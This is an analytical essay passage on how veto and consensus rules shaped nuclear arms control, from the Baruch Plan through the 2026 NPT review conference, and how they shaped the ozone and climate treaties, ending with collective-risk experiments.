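Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. As Goldschmidt points out, the United States would have disarmed alone, with no international check on anyone else.

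Each side wanted the other to give up its main protection first. The United States was sending its wartime army home and relied on the bomb to offset Soviet divisions in Europe. The Soviet Union relied on secrecy about the location of its factories and bases, which made them harder to bomb. Under Baruch's plan, a survey of the world's uranium would come early, so the United States would learn where Soviet deposits were while it was still making bombs. It could then abandon the plan at little loss. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, objected at the time that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining cards, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium, and that the plan required it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue.

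When neither side will move first, the usual solution is for both to take small, matching steps. But in 1946 the United States had atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none, so few steps could be matched. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have given the United States a list of Soviet targets to bomb.

The Soviet Union moved towards accepting inspection in November 1946, when Stalin approved a call for a permanent international system, according to documents from his files summarised in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In June 1947 Gromyko proposed a control commission with its own inspectors, access to mines and plants, and the right to investigate suspected violations. Countries would keep their own plants, and the commission could only recommend action against violators to the Security Council, where the veto applied. Goldschmidt thought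 the proposal very close to the system that most of the world accepted twenty years later. The Western majority considered it too weak, and in April 1948 a working committee voted nine to two to stop discussing it, according to *SOVIET ATOMIC CONTROL PLAN IS REJECTED*, a news report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past.

### The votes and the veto of 1948

Baruch forced a vote on 30 December 1946. Ten members of the Commission voted for a report that contained the main points of his plan, none voted against, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Kihss (1946) reported in the newspaper article *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* that the veto over punishments was the only major point still in dispute. Zaidi and Dafoe mistakenly place this vote in the Security Council and write that observers understood the two abstentions as a veto. No member of the Commission had a veto,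 and the report passed. But the plan itself needed a treaty, which would have been pointless without the Soviet Union.

The Commission carried on until May 1948, when it reported an impasse after more than 200 meetings. The United States then proposed a Security Council resolution approving the majority's plan. On 22 June nine members voted for it, but the Soviet Union vetoed it, and Ukraine also voted against. Canada immediately proposed sending the reports to the General Assembly instead, and the Council agreed by nine votes to none.

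The United States had expected this veto and planned for both votes. In a telegram that month, the State Department told the US delegation that Soviet agreement was unlikely and that a friendly member should have the shorter resolution ready. The department wanted the debate to show the world that the Soviet Union was refusing a sound plan, and to end by July, when Ukraine and then the Soviet Union would chair the Council.

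In November the Assembly, where no country has a veto, approved the plan by 40 votes to 6, according to a chronology held by ICAAD, an advocacy group. The vote had no effect, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb the following August.

### Would dropping the veto clause have saved the plan?

Zaidi and Dafoe call the veto strategically irrelevant to the Baruch Plan, as Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann had all argued in 1946. If a great power broke the treaty and started building bombs, the others could stop it only by threatening war. They could make that threat with or without a Security Council vote, and a vote would not make a war against the Soviet Union any easier to fight.

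The clause did do some damage. It let Soviet diplomats present their refusal as a defence of the UN Charter, and Baruch had stressed it so much in public that he could hardly back down. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates were privately calling the clause "unrealistic" as soon as Baruch had finished speaking. French, Dutch and Australian delegates tried to steer the talks towards technical questions, where agreement looked easier, but the Americans kept returning to the veto. Without the clause, the talks would probably have been friendlier.

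The two sides would still have disagreed about who should own the plants and who should go first. In 1947 Gromyko called international ownership, the core of the plan, "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable". Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years and saw little reason to trade it away. Few of them knew how small the American stockpile was. A war plan of January 1946 assumed 196 bombs when there were about seven. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that failure was "overdetermined", meaning that removing any one cause would not have saved the plan. They acknowledge that historians know much less about the Soviet side than about the American.

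Goldschmidt was more hopeful. He believed that if the Commission had agreed on something like the Soviet proposal of 1947, and every state had joined, the world might have slowed the arms race considerably or even avoided it. He also rightly noted that the American stockpile was then so small that Washington could not have hidden many bombs, but this did not make a secret Soviet programme any easier to find. The first Soviet reactor had started up days before the vote of December 1946, and the diplomats in New York knew nothing about it. Goldschmidt's hope depends on Stalin shutting it down or opening it to inspectors, and neither seems likely.

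### What the permanent members have agreed on

States eventually settled the question of who should go first by setting no deadline for disarmament. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which had all tested a weapon before 1967 and are also the five permanent members of the Security Council. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In exchange, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty has 191 parties. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

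The Security Council has acted most firmly on nuclear weapons when the target was outside its five permanent members. Early in 2004 the world learned that Abdul Qadeer Khan, a central figure in Pakistan's nuclear programme, had been selling enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Treaties bind governments, but Khan's network consisted of private dealers in several countries. That April the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1540, which requires every state to outlaw attempts by non-state groups to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to guard the relevant materials and to control their export. It took effect immediately and bound India, Israel and Pakistan, which a treaty would not have done without their consent.

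Several governments complained that the Council's fifteen members were making law for every other state, and China insisted on removing a passage about intercepting ships. Enforcement is weak because states report to a committee that cannot impose penalties, and the resolution does not address reducing the arsenals of the five permanent members. Still, it is the nearest the Council has come to general legislation on a catastrophic risk.

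North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions five days later. It tightened them repeatedly until December 2017, restricting North Korea's trade in coal and oil and its earnings from workers abroad. The resolutions were binding and all passed unanimously, even though China is North Korea's ally and by far its largest trading partner. North Korea still carried out five more tests over the same period, because its government valued nuclear weapons more than the trade it lost.

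The permanent members have an obvious reason to cooperate on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Each new nuclear state weakens their own advantage, makes it riskier for them to intervene in its region and may lead its neighbours to build bombs too. Resolution 1540 required few changes from them because they already had most of the controls it called for. They have less reason to limit their own weapons, because a state that accepts a limit bears the burden while its rivals share the benefit. Countries without nuclear weapons also benefit from non-proliferation, since they are safer if their neighbours have none, which is why so many joined the NPT. The five do not always act on their shared interest. When India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, the Council condemned the tests but imposed no sanctions.

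### The unequal bargain

States without nuclear weapons say that they have kept their commitments under the NPT and that the five nuclear states have not. In 1995 they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely, partly in return for renewed promises of disarmament. The nuclear states have since made many of their weapons more capable, and China is quickly expanding its arsenal.

The nuclear states answer that Article VI requires negotiation but sets no deadline, and that they cannot disarm safely while rivals threaten them. The Western powers add that their weapons protect allies who might otherwise build their own. They can also point to the fall in the world's warheads from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 today. Most of that reduction came before 2010, though, and much of it came through agreements that Washington and Moscow made outside the UN.

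In 2017 the complaining states tried a different voting rule, negotiating a treaty to ban nuclear weapons at a UN conference that could decide by majority. 122 states voted for the treaty and one voted against. The nuclear-armed states stayed away from the conference, and none has joined the treaty since. Supporters hope the ban will slowly make nuclear weapons disreputable, as happened with landmines. So far it has bound only countries that had already given up nuclear weapons or never had them.

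### Russia's vetoes of 2024

From 2009 a panel of independent experts tracked breaches of the North Korea sanctions for the Council. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the panel's renewal, with thirteen members in favour and China abstaining. Russia argued that the sanctions no longer suited the situation, that the Council should review them regularly or give them an end date, and that the experts had become a channel for Western claims. Western governments replied that Russia was buying North Korean shells and missiles for its war in Ukraine and did not want anyone to document it. The timing favours their account, because Russia had voted to renew the panel a year earlier.

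The sanctions themselves stayed in force because they had no end date, and the United States could veto any attempt to lift them. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, later set up their own monitoring team. It can publish the same kind of evidence, but it has no UN mandate, and governments that distrust Washington can more easily dismiss its findings.

Four weeks after that veto, Russia blocked an American and Japanese draft on nuclear weapons in orbit, again with thirteen votes in favour and a Chinese abstention. The United States had said that Russia was developing a nuclear device to destroy satellites, which Russia denied. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already forbids states to station weapons of mass destruction in orbit. The draft repeated that ban and urged states not to develop such weapons. Russia called it a political stunt and said a serious text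 would ban every kind of weapon in space. Russia put its own draft to a vote in May and received seven votes in favour, two short of the minimum, and seven against. American officials objected that nobody could verify so broad a ban.

Under majority rule, the North Korea panel would have kept working, because it did not need Russia's cooperation. A resolution on orbital weapons would have added a little political pressure, but it could not have stopped a Russian satellite programme.

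### New START and the 2026 review conference

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. Russia suspended its part in inspections and data exchanges in 2023 but said it would respect the caps. Before the treaty expired, Russia offered to keep to them for another year if the United States did the same. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that Russia and China were still urging Washington to consider the offer at the conference that spring. The United States wanted talks that included China. China's delegate replied that the country with the largest arsenal was trying to shift its responsibility onto others, and that China had no interest in such talks.

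Both positions make some sense. If only the United States and Russia accept limits, the United States could face two rivals with large arsenals. If China joins them, it would be accepting limits with a far smaller arsenal than either. But as long as Washington and Beijing each wait for the other to agree to their terms, no treaty limits any of the three arsenals.

Parties to the NPT hold a review conference about every five years, and in practice they adopt its conclusions by consensus. The 2026 conference ended in New York on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and Russia blocked it in 2022 over Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant.

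This time the main dispute was over Iran. The United States and Israel had attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and gone to war with Iran again in February 2026. The final draft contained the sentence "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the American delegation insisted on keeping Iran in the text. Iran refused to be singled out and complained that the draft no longer included an earlier passage condemning the attacks. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the draft forward, so no state formally blocked it.

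By then the nuclear states had already weakened the draft. The five disagreed about almost everything else, but Flatoff and Kimball found that they worked together to remove specific commitments on their own weapons. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists items removed between the first draft and the last, including a successor to New START, a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, criticism of expanding arsenals and a halt to the production of bomb material. American diplomats also tried to delete a passage urging the nuclear states to ratify the 1996 ban on nuclear tests, but the majority kept it in. Ireland, speaking for a group of six non-nuclear states, said it had expected more flexibility from the nuclear powers. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the nuclear powers not to assume that others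 would keep their promises indefinitely.

The final draft might well have passed under majority rule, since even the United States said it was ready to accept it. But the non-nuclear majority had agreed to such a weak text only because it needed the consent of the five nuclear states. If it could have outvoted them, it would probably have kept the stronger first draft, which they could have ignored. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failure to their resistance to serious disarmament talks as well as to the war with Iran. That seems right, since Iran was the reason no document was adopted, but the document would have changed little anyway because of the five.

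### The Iran monitoring panel

The dispute over Iran returned to the Security Council in September, when members argued over whether UN sanctions on the country still existed. In 2015 Iran had agreed with six powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief, and the Council endorsed the deal in resolution 2231. The Western negotiators knew that Russia or China might veto any later attempt to punish Iran, so they had the resolution include a mechanism, which diplomats called "snapback", that a veto could not block. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote.

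Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran in August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. Russia and China say that the three had no right to do so, because they had not kept their own side of the deal and had skipped its procedure for settling disputes. They also argue that all the sanctions ended for good on 18 October 2025, when resolution 2231 was due to expire. The Western governments answer that the sanctions were back in force three weeks before that date. If the three European states were entitled to trigger the snapback, no sanctions relief remained to become permanent in October. No court can give a binding ruling on whether they were.

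On 17 September 2026 the United States asked the Security Council to extend for a year the panel of experts meant to monitor sanctions on Iran. Eleven members voted in favour, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, and Russia and China vetoed it. The National (2026) quotes the Russian ambassador as saying that the draft had no legal basis and would only raise tensions. The American delegate said the panel would have exposed forbidden military cooperation between Iran and its partners, and the British delegate accused Russia of taking Iranian-designed drones for use in Ukraine. Russia's legal objection and its interest in secrecy were both reasons to veto the extension, so we cannot tell from the vote which mattered more. Russia and China had voted for the original sanctions between 2006 and 2010, before the war in Ukraine made Iran a useful supplier to Moscow.

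Even without the veto, the panel might have done no work, because it had existed only on paper for a year. The Times of Israel's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reports that the Secretary-General had proposed members but nobody had approved them. According to The National, Russia and China had rejected eight candidates in April, and the committee overseeing the sanctions had no chair because Council members could not agree on who should lead such bodies. Sanctions committees work by consensus, so a state that loses a vote in the Council can still obstruct their work.

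The IAEA's governing board can decide by majority. A week before the veto, it called on Iran to correct its breaches of inspection rules and asked for the matter to go to the Security Council, its first such referral in twenty years. Inspectors have been unable to verify Iran's stock of enriched uranium since the attacks of June 2025. The agency's figure is 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from the 90 per cent normally used in weapons. A sanctions panel could have traced shipments and payments, but inspectors would need Iran to let them in to find out where that uranium is now.

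## Ozone and climate: two treaties with different results

No state has a special veto in the UN's treaties on the ozone layer and the climate, and the five permanent members of the Security Council have the same formal rights in negotiations as any other party. Nearly every government has joined both treaties, and both deal with gases that spread through the whole atmosphere. Under the ozone treaty, governments have ended almost all use of the chemicals it first covered. But global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are roughly two-thirds higher than when governments agreed the climate convention in 1992.

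### How the Montreal Protocol works

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone there. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. In March 1985 governments signed a framework treaty in Vienna that set no limits on CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, the "ozone hole". In September 1987 governments signed the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987). Its first version required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999.

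A country could still have stayed out of the treaty and sold CFCs to everyone else, so Article 4 restricts trade. Members may not import the listed chemicals from non-members or export them to non-members, and the treaty provides for similar bans on products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-member is exempt only if it meets the treaty's limits and reports its data.

In the ten-state example of free riding, the last state got 27 by staying out and 20 by contributing. A trade ban that reduced an outsider's payoff by more than 7 would make joining the better choice. But a ban does little harm to outsiders if only a few states apply it, so the treaty could not take effect until eleven states with two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it. After that, each new member increased the losses that the remaining states would face by staying out.

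Trade bans alone would have left poor countries to pay for a problem that rich countries had mostly caused. The treaty gave developing countries that used few CFCs ten extra years to comply, but China and India, which expected to build many refrigerators, still stayed out. In London in 1990, the members agreed to create a Multilateral Fund to cover the agreed extra cost of switching to other chemicals. Rich members pay into it according to the UN's scale of contributions. The United States opposed the fund at first, partly because it feared setting a precedent for climate change, but dropped its opposition shortly before the meeting. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion in spending.

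The treaty also gives some protection to developing countries that cannot comply because of inadequate funding. Under Article 5, such a country can notify the other members, who then cannot start non-compliance procedures against it until they have met to consider the case.

The third device is the members' power to tighten the limits without a new treaty. They must first try to reach consensus on an "adjustment". If they fail, they can adopt it by two-thirds of those voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The decision binds every member, normally after six months, and no parliament has to ratify it. In 1990 and 1992 the members used adjustments to replace the industrial countries' obligation to halve the main CFCs by 1999 with an obligation to phase them out completely by 1996.

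An adjustment can only change the rules for chemicals already on the list. Adding a new one takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In Kigali in 2016, the members adopted an amendment to add hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs. These chemicals do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases.

The members have never needed to vote on an adjustment. A lone objector knows it could be outvoted, which probably makes it more willing to compromise. But most governments wanted the tighter limits anyway, so the voting rule may have changed little. An outvoted state could leave on a year's notice, but it would then face the trade bans, so the voting rule works better than it would in a treaty that members can leave without penalty.

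### What acting alone was worth to the United States

In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that following the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion. It put the benefits to Americans at about $3.6 trillion if other countries followed the protocol too, mostly because fewer people would die of skin cancer. If only the United States cut its use of ozone-depleting chemicals, the agency estimated that the benefits would still be about $1.4 trillion.

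These figures are rough because they count effects as far ahead as 2165 and put a money value on each death avoided. But the estimated benefit of acting alone was about 65 times the cost, so acting alone would have been worthwhile even if the estimate was far off. The law scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), argues that this is a large part of why the treaty succeeded. The United States, the largest economy, had enough reason to act without waiting for other countries. It also stood to gain another $2.2 trillion if the rest of the world joined, which gave it a strong reason to press other governments to join and to help pay for their transition.

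The United States faced very different incentives under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for industrial countries. The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated its cost to the United States at about $325 billion and the benefit at about $12 billion. Cutting emissions alone would have brought the country almost no benefit.

Britain's behaviour supports the view that national interest explains the different results. According to Orszag and Dinan, two economists who commented on the article, Britain was slow to accept limits on ozone-depleting chemicals but actively supported limits on greenhouse gases, while the United States did the reverse. Both countries negotiated under the same rules in each case.

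Sunstein may accept the estimates too readily, though. In a reply, the environmental lawyer Daniel Magraw questioned the reliability of cost–benefit analysis and thought the comparison played down differences between the two problems. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, came to support international limits in 1986, before the treaty existed, whereas fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy. The climate figures are also old. Solar panels cost about 90 per cent less than they did in 2010, so cutting emissions now costs far less than was estimated for Kyoto. Sunstein also wrote that the problem would not shrink much even if the United States and China stopped emitting altogether, which is hard to accept now that the two produce more than two-fifths of the world's carbon dioxide emissions.

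### Is the ozone layer recovering?

The size of the ozone hole over Antarctica varies a lot with the weather. WMO (2026), the UN's meteorological agency, ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade and reached 27 million square kilometres on 18 September, according to findings by the US agencies NASA and NOAA reported in *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (The Pulse of NH, 2026). The researchers attribute its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, a ring of winds that traps cold air over the pole. They estimate that the hole would have been 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals in the air were still at their 2000 levels.

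Neither year is much use for judging the treaty, because the chemicals take decades to break down. In 2022, the scientific panel that advises the treaty's members expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The NASA and NOAA researchers now expect Antarctic ozone to recover by the 2070s. Deutschlandfunk's *Ozonloch über der Antarktis so klein wie selten* (2026) reports that Celeste Saulo, who heads WMO, credits the protocol.

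Compliance has been good but imperfect. In 2018 scientists announced that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had dropped sharply. Monitoring stations in other countries can measure CFCs in the air, so scientists could detect the problem without permission to inspect factories.

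### Why the climate conference has no voting rule

The 1992 UN climate convention required its members to adopt rules of procedure at their first annual conference of the parties (COP). At that meeting, in Berlin in 1995, they failed to agree on draft rule 42, which covers voting. They have applied only the other draft rules ever since, according to *Efter Cop31* in the Swedish magazine Miljö & Utveckling. Oil exporters had insisted on consensus for major decisions. Several rich countries wanted consensus for decisions about money, because developing countries have most of the votes and could otherwise have voted to make them pay more. The ozone treaty avoids this problem by requiring a majority among rich countries and a majority among developing countries.

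The conference has no voting rule, so it works by consensus, and adopting a voting rule would also require consensus. Chris Bowen, the Australian climate minister who ran the negotiations at COP31 in November 2026, complained that "you also need consensus to change consensus", according to National Herald's *COP31 deadlock renews calls to reform UN climate summit decision-making*.

Article 15 of the climate convention lets members amend the convention by a three-quarters majority if all efforts at consensus fail. Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed such an amendment in 2011 to allow voting. The proposal has been on the provisional agenda for years, and the conference put it on hold again on 9 November 2026, according to Goodfellow (2026) in *The COP we need*, a blog that campaigns for voting.

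About 148 states would have to vote in favour if every member took part. The amendment would then take effect only after three-quarters of the members had ratified it, and only for those that had. Saudi Arabia could refuse to ratify and go on insisting that nobody could outvote it. Supporters would also have to get the proposal onto the agenda, which members also adopt by consensus. A government that wants to use this route needs a very large coalition and must accept a bitter fight over whether the result is valid.

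### Copenhagen and Cancún

At COP15 in Copenhagen in December 2009, the leaders of about two dozen countries drafted a deal after the wider negotiations had stalled. The United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled the most contested points in a smaller meeting. The Copenhagen Accord set a goal of keeping warming below 2°C and promised developing countries $100 billion a year by 2020. When it reached the full conference, Tuvalu, Venezuela, Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua and Sudan were among the countries that objected. Tuvalu thought 2°C of warming would doom it, and others complained that a few powerful countries had written the text in private. The conference "took note" of the Accord, which gave it no formal standing, though about 140 countries later endorsed it.

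A year later in Cancún, the Mexican hosts consulted more widely and brought back much of the same content. Only Bolivia objected, because it considered the pledges far too weak. Patricia Espinosa, the Mexican foreign minister, who chaired the talks, ruled that consensus did not mean unanimity and did not give one country a veto, and the agreements passed.

So the effect of the consensus rule depends partly on who is objecting and whether the chair is willing to overrule them. In Doha in 2012, the chair gavelled through a package over Russia's objection. The following June, Russia, with Belarus and Ukraine, held up one of the convention's working bodies for an entire two-week session over a procedural complaint. Bolivia had no comparable leverage. A chair who overrules one small state risks a protest, but overruling several major oil producers could stop the negotiations.

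### The collapse at Antalya

COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, closed on 22 November 2026, two days late. It produced no cover decision, the text that sets out a conference's overall political direction. The last COP without one was in 2009, according to European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026).

In Dubai in 2023, governments agreed by consensus to contribute to "transitioning away from fossil fuels". The main dispute at Antalya was over whether to repeat that phrase. A group of oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia, joined by Russia, refused. Bowen said afterwards that Saudi Arabia had insisted "these words must be out" (Goodfellow, *The COP We Need #7*, 2026). The final draft did not mention fossil fuels but kept references to carbon capture, techniques for trapping carbon dioxide before it reaches the air (Mail & Guardian, *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil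 fuel and finance divisions deepen*, 2026). Opponents feared that governments would use carbon capture to justify pumping more oil and gas. The European Union, Panama and the Marshall Islands were among those that objected. The conference's Turkish president, Murat Kurum, concluded that "these decisions have not been adopted" (allAfrica, *COP31 Fails to Reach Consensus On Antalya Pact*).

The oil exporters used their power to keep the phrase out of the draft, and the Europeans and their allies used the same power to stop a draft that lacked it. The head of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, defended the draft by pointing out that it recalled the whole Dubai agreement and that producers had been willing to accept it. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU. They write for Third World Network, which argues for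 developing countries' interests, and they rely heavily on unnamed negotiators. One negotiator called the European demand hypocritical because Europe had been turning to Africa for gas. African governments objected separately that the draft did not specify the baseline from which rich countries would triple their funding for adaptation to climate change.

The accounts also differ on numbers, and there is no official tally because no vote was held. European Parliament Research writes that more than 130 members refused to adopt the draft. Chatterjee and Kung report that the EU claimed 130 supporters for a plan to phase out fossil fuels, and that groups containing over 100 developing countries did not support it. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) attributes the rejection only to the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable nations. Some of the disagreement may come from conflating support for the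 Dubai phrase, support for a detailed plan and refusal of the final draft.

If 130 states wanted the phrase, they would have adopted it under a simple-majority rule, but a two-thirds rule would have required 132 votes if all 197 states had voted. If Chatterjee and Kung are closer to the truth, the majority might have overruled the EU and adopted the draft without the phrase. China and India did not formally object to that draft, according to *Fracasso da COP31 reacende pressão por reforma das negociações climáticas da ONU* in the Brazilian magazine Veja. Under the ozone treaty's rule, the EU and its allies could probably have blocked the draft, because they make up most of the richer group. To adopt the phrase, they would also have needed a majority of the developing countries.

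Neither version would have forced a country to cut oil production, because under the 2015 Paris Agreement each country sets its own target, and cover decisions mostly state shared goals. Governments had already agreed to the disputed phrase in Dubai, and global fossil fuel emissions still reached a record in 2025.

Voting might matter more for the conference's practical work. Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B* reports that the conference adopted 46 decisions, including one on who governs a fund for adaptation. But the conference failed to adopt a decision on the programme for cutting emissions. Saudi Arabia and Russia had objected to it, according to the Centre for Science and Environment, a Delhi think tank cited in Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026). A vote could have let that work continue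 without requiring anything of either country.

Defenders of consensus point to the Paris Agreement. Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, said it had helped lower projected end-of-century warming from almost 5°C to 2.6°C, though much of the drop is also due to cheap renewable energy. He now wants outside advice on reform. During the talks, Panama called for a path to simple majority voting. The European Commission says it will propose changes, while the Arab Group says consensus is the only way forward. Members also failed to agree at Antalya on an agenda item about how they make decisions, so it goes to the next conference, in Addis Ababa in 2027.

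### American entries and exits

| Date | What the United States did |
| --- | --- |
| 1992 | Ratified the climate convention with the Senate's consent |
| July 1997 | Senate voted 95–0 against any treaty that limited rich countries' emissions but not developing countries', or that would seriously harm the US economy |
| November 1998 | Signed the Kyoto Protocol, but President Clinton never sent it to the Senate |
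| March 2001 | President Bush rejected Kyoto |
| September 2016 | President Obama joined the Paris Agreement without a Senate vote |
| November 2020 | Left Paris, three years after President Trump announced it |
| February 2021 | Rejoined under President Biden |
| January 2026 | Left Paris again, a year after Trump gave notice. He also ordered withdrawal from the climate convention itself, which takes effect a year after formal notice |

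The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol in 1988 by 83 votes to none. A president needs two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty in the usual way, and no climate treaty with binding limits has come close. Obama could join the Paris Agreement on his own authority because it did not make emission targets legally binding. In the last hours of the Paris conference, American lawyers noticed that one sentence said developed countries "shall" set economy-wide targets. The French hosts changed it to "should", which weakened the text for all developed countries because the US Senate was expected to reject binding targets.

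If one president can join an agreement alone, the next president can also withdraw from it. Other governments have to plan for this because cutting emissions requires early spending on power stations and railways that last for decades. In the pact of four states from the first section, each spends 10 and gets 12. If one member drops out after the others have spent their money, each of the others gets only 9 and loses 1. The pact is worth 2 to each of them if that member is certain to stay, but only half a point on average if it is as likely to leave as to stay. If the chance of it staying is below one in three, the pact is not worth joining.

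Broken funding pledges have a similar effect. In 2014 Obama pledged $3 billion to the Green Climate Fund, which pays for projects in developing countries, and delivered $1 billion. Biden paid another $1 billion and pledged more. In 2025 Trump cancelled about $4 billion in outstanding pledges. Many developing countries had made part of their own plans conditional on foreign help, so the broken pledges gave them a reason to do less.

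It is harder to show that the exits have made other countries reduce their own climate efforts. No other government had followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement by the Antalya conference. China installs record amounts of solar power for reasons that have little to do with American policy, such as cleaner air and a profitable export industry. Most countries missed the February 2025 deadline for new climate targets, but many had also missed earlier deadlines when the United States was a member.

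### The Security Council vote of 2021

On 13 December 2021, Ireland and Niger put a draft resolution on climate change and security to a vote in the Security Council. Twelve members voted in favour, Russia and India voted against, and China abstained. Only the Russian vote counted as a veto, because India held an elected seat.

The draft asked the Secretary-General to make the security risks of climate change a central part of the UN's work on preventing conflict and to report on them within two years. Niger and other supporters argued that drought and shrinking farmland were already adding to violence in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, and that UN missions needed to plan for it. More than 110 countries co-sponsored the text.

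Russia objected that the draft treated climate change as a general threat to peace. It said this would distract the Council from the particular causes of each conflict and could give it an excuse to intervene in almost any country. India said climate policy belonged in the climate convention, where every country takes part and rich countries have accepted greater responsibility. India accused the rich countries of trying to shift the discussion while failing to deliver the money they had promised. China also doubted that the Council had the expertise.

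The case against letting the Security Council regulate emissions is strong, but it doesn't apply to the draft, which left emissions to the climate convention and dealt with peacekeeping and conflict prevention, the Council's ordinary business. Five of the Council's fifteen members have a veto, including the world's two largest emitters, China and the United States. The Council could order poor countries to cut emissions, but it could not order either of those two to do so without their agreement. Its usual tools, sanctions and military force, would also do little to replace coal plants. Russia feared that a future Council might use the text to justify later interventions, but it would have kept its veto over any such step.

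Without the veto, the draft would have passed. UN missions would probably have reported on drought and flooding more regularly, but the draft would not have reduced emissions. Missions already did some of this reporting. The UN had also set up a small office on climate and security in 2018, and the Council had mentioned climate effects in resolutions on particular places, such as the Lake Chad region.

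### Experiments with a dangerous threshold

Parts of the climate may have thresholds beyond which change becomes abrupt or irreversible, such as the loss of the Greenland ice sheet. The comparison so far has assumed that damage rises steadily with emissions. A threshold could help cooperation, because a state may do its share if it knows that doing less would bring disaster on itself. Economists and biologists have tested this idea in the laboratory.

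*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment with 30 groups of six students. Each student started with €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account in each of ten rounds. If a group collected €120, a fair share of €20 each, its members kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, they lost it all with a probability that differed between groups.

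| Chance of losing everything if the group falls short | Average left for a student who pays nothing and whose group falls short | Left after paying a fair share and reaching the target | Groups that reached the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 per cent | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50 per cent | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10 per cent | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

When the risk was 10 per cent, it made sense to gamble. It is more worrying that half the groups failed when the risk was 90 per cent and paying was clearly better. Those groups came close, raising €113 on average. The players could not talk to one another, so a group could fall short because each member hoped somebody else would cover the gap.

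*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment in which 40 groups of ten players could negotiate. Each player had ten chips worth 10 cents each and ten worth €1 each, and could propose a group target and announce a pledge before deciding how many chips to contribute. Every chip contributed paid 5 cents to each of the ten players. If the group fell short of a threshold, each player lost €15. Half the groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. The others knew only that it lay between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. Within each half, some groups faced an uncertain loss of between €10 and €20 instead of the fixed €15.

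Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 avoided the loss, and knowing how large the loss would be made little difference. When the threshold was uncertain, no group contributed enough to be sure of avoiding the loss, and most contributed so little that they were certain to suffer it.

One player's last chip shows why:

1. Suppose the threshold is 150 and the other nine players have contributed 135. The tenth can supply the missing 15 with ten cheap chips and five expensive ones, at a cost of €6, and avoid a loss of €15. It pays to contribute as long as the others do, so the players mainly need to coordinate.
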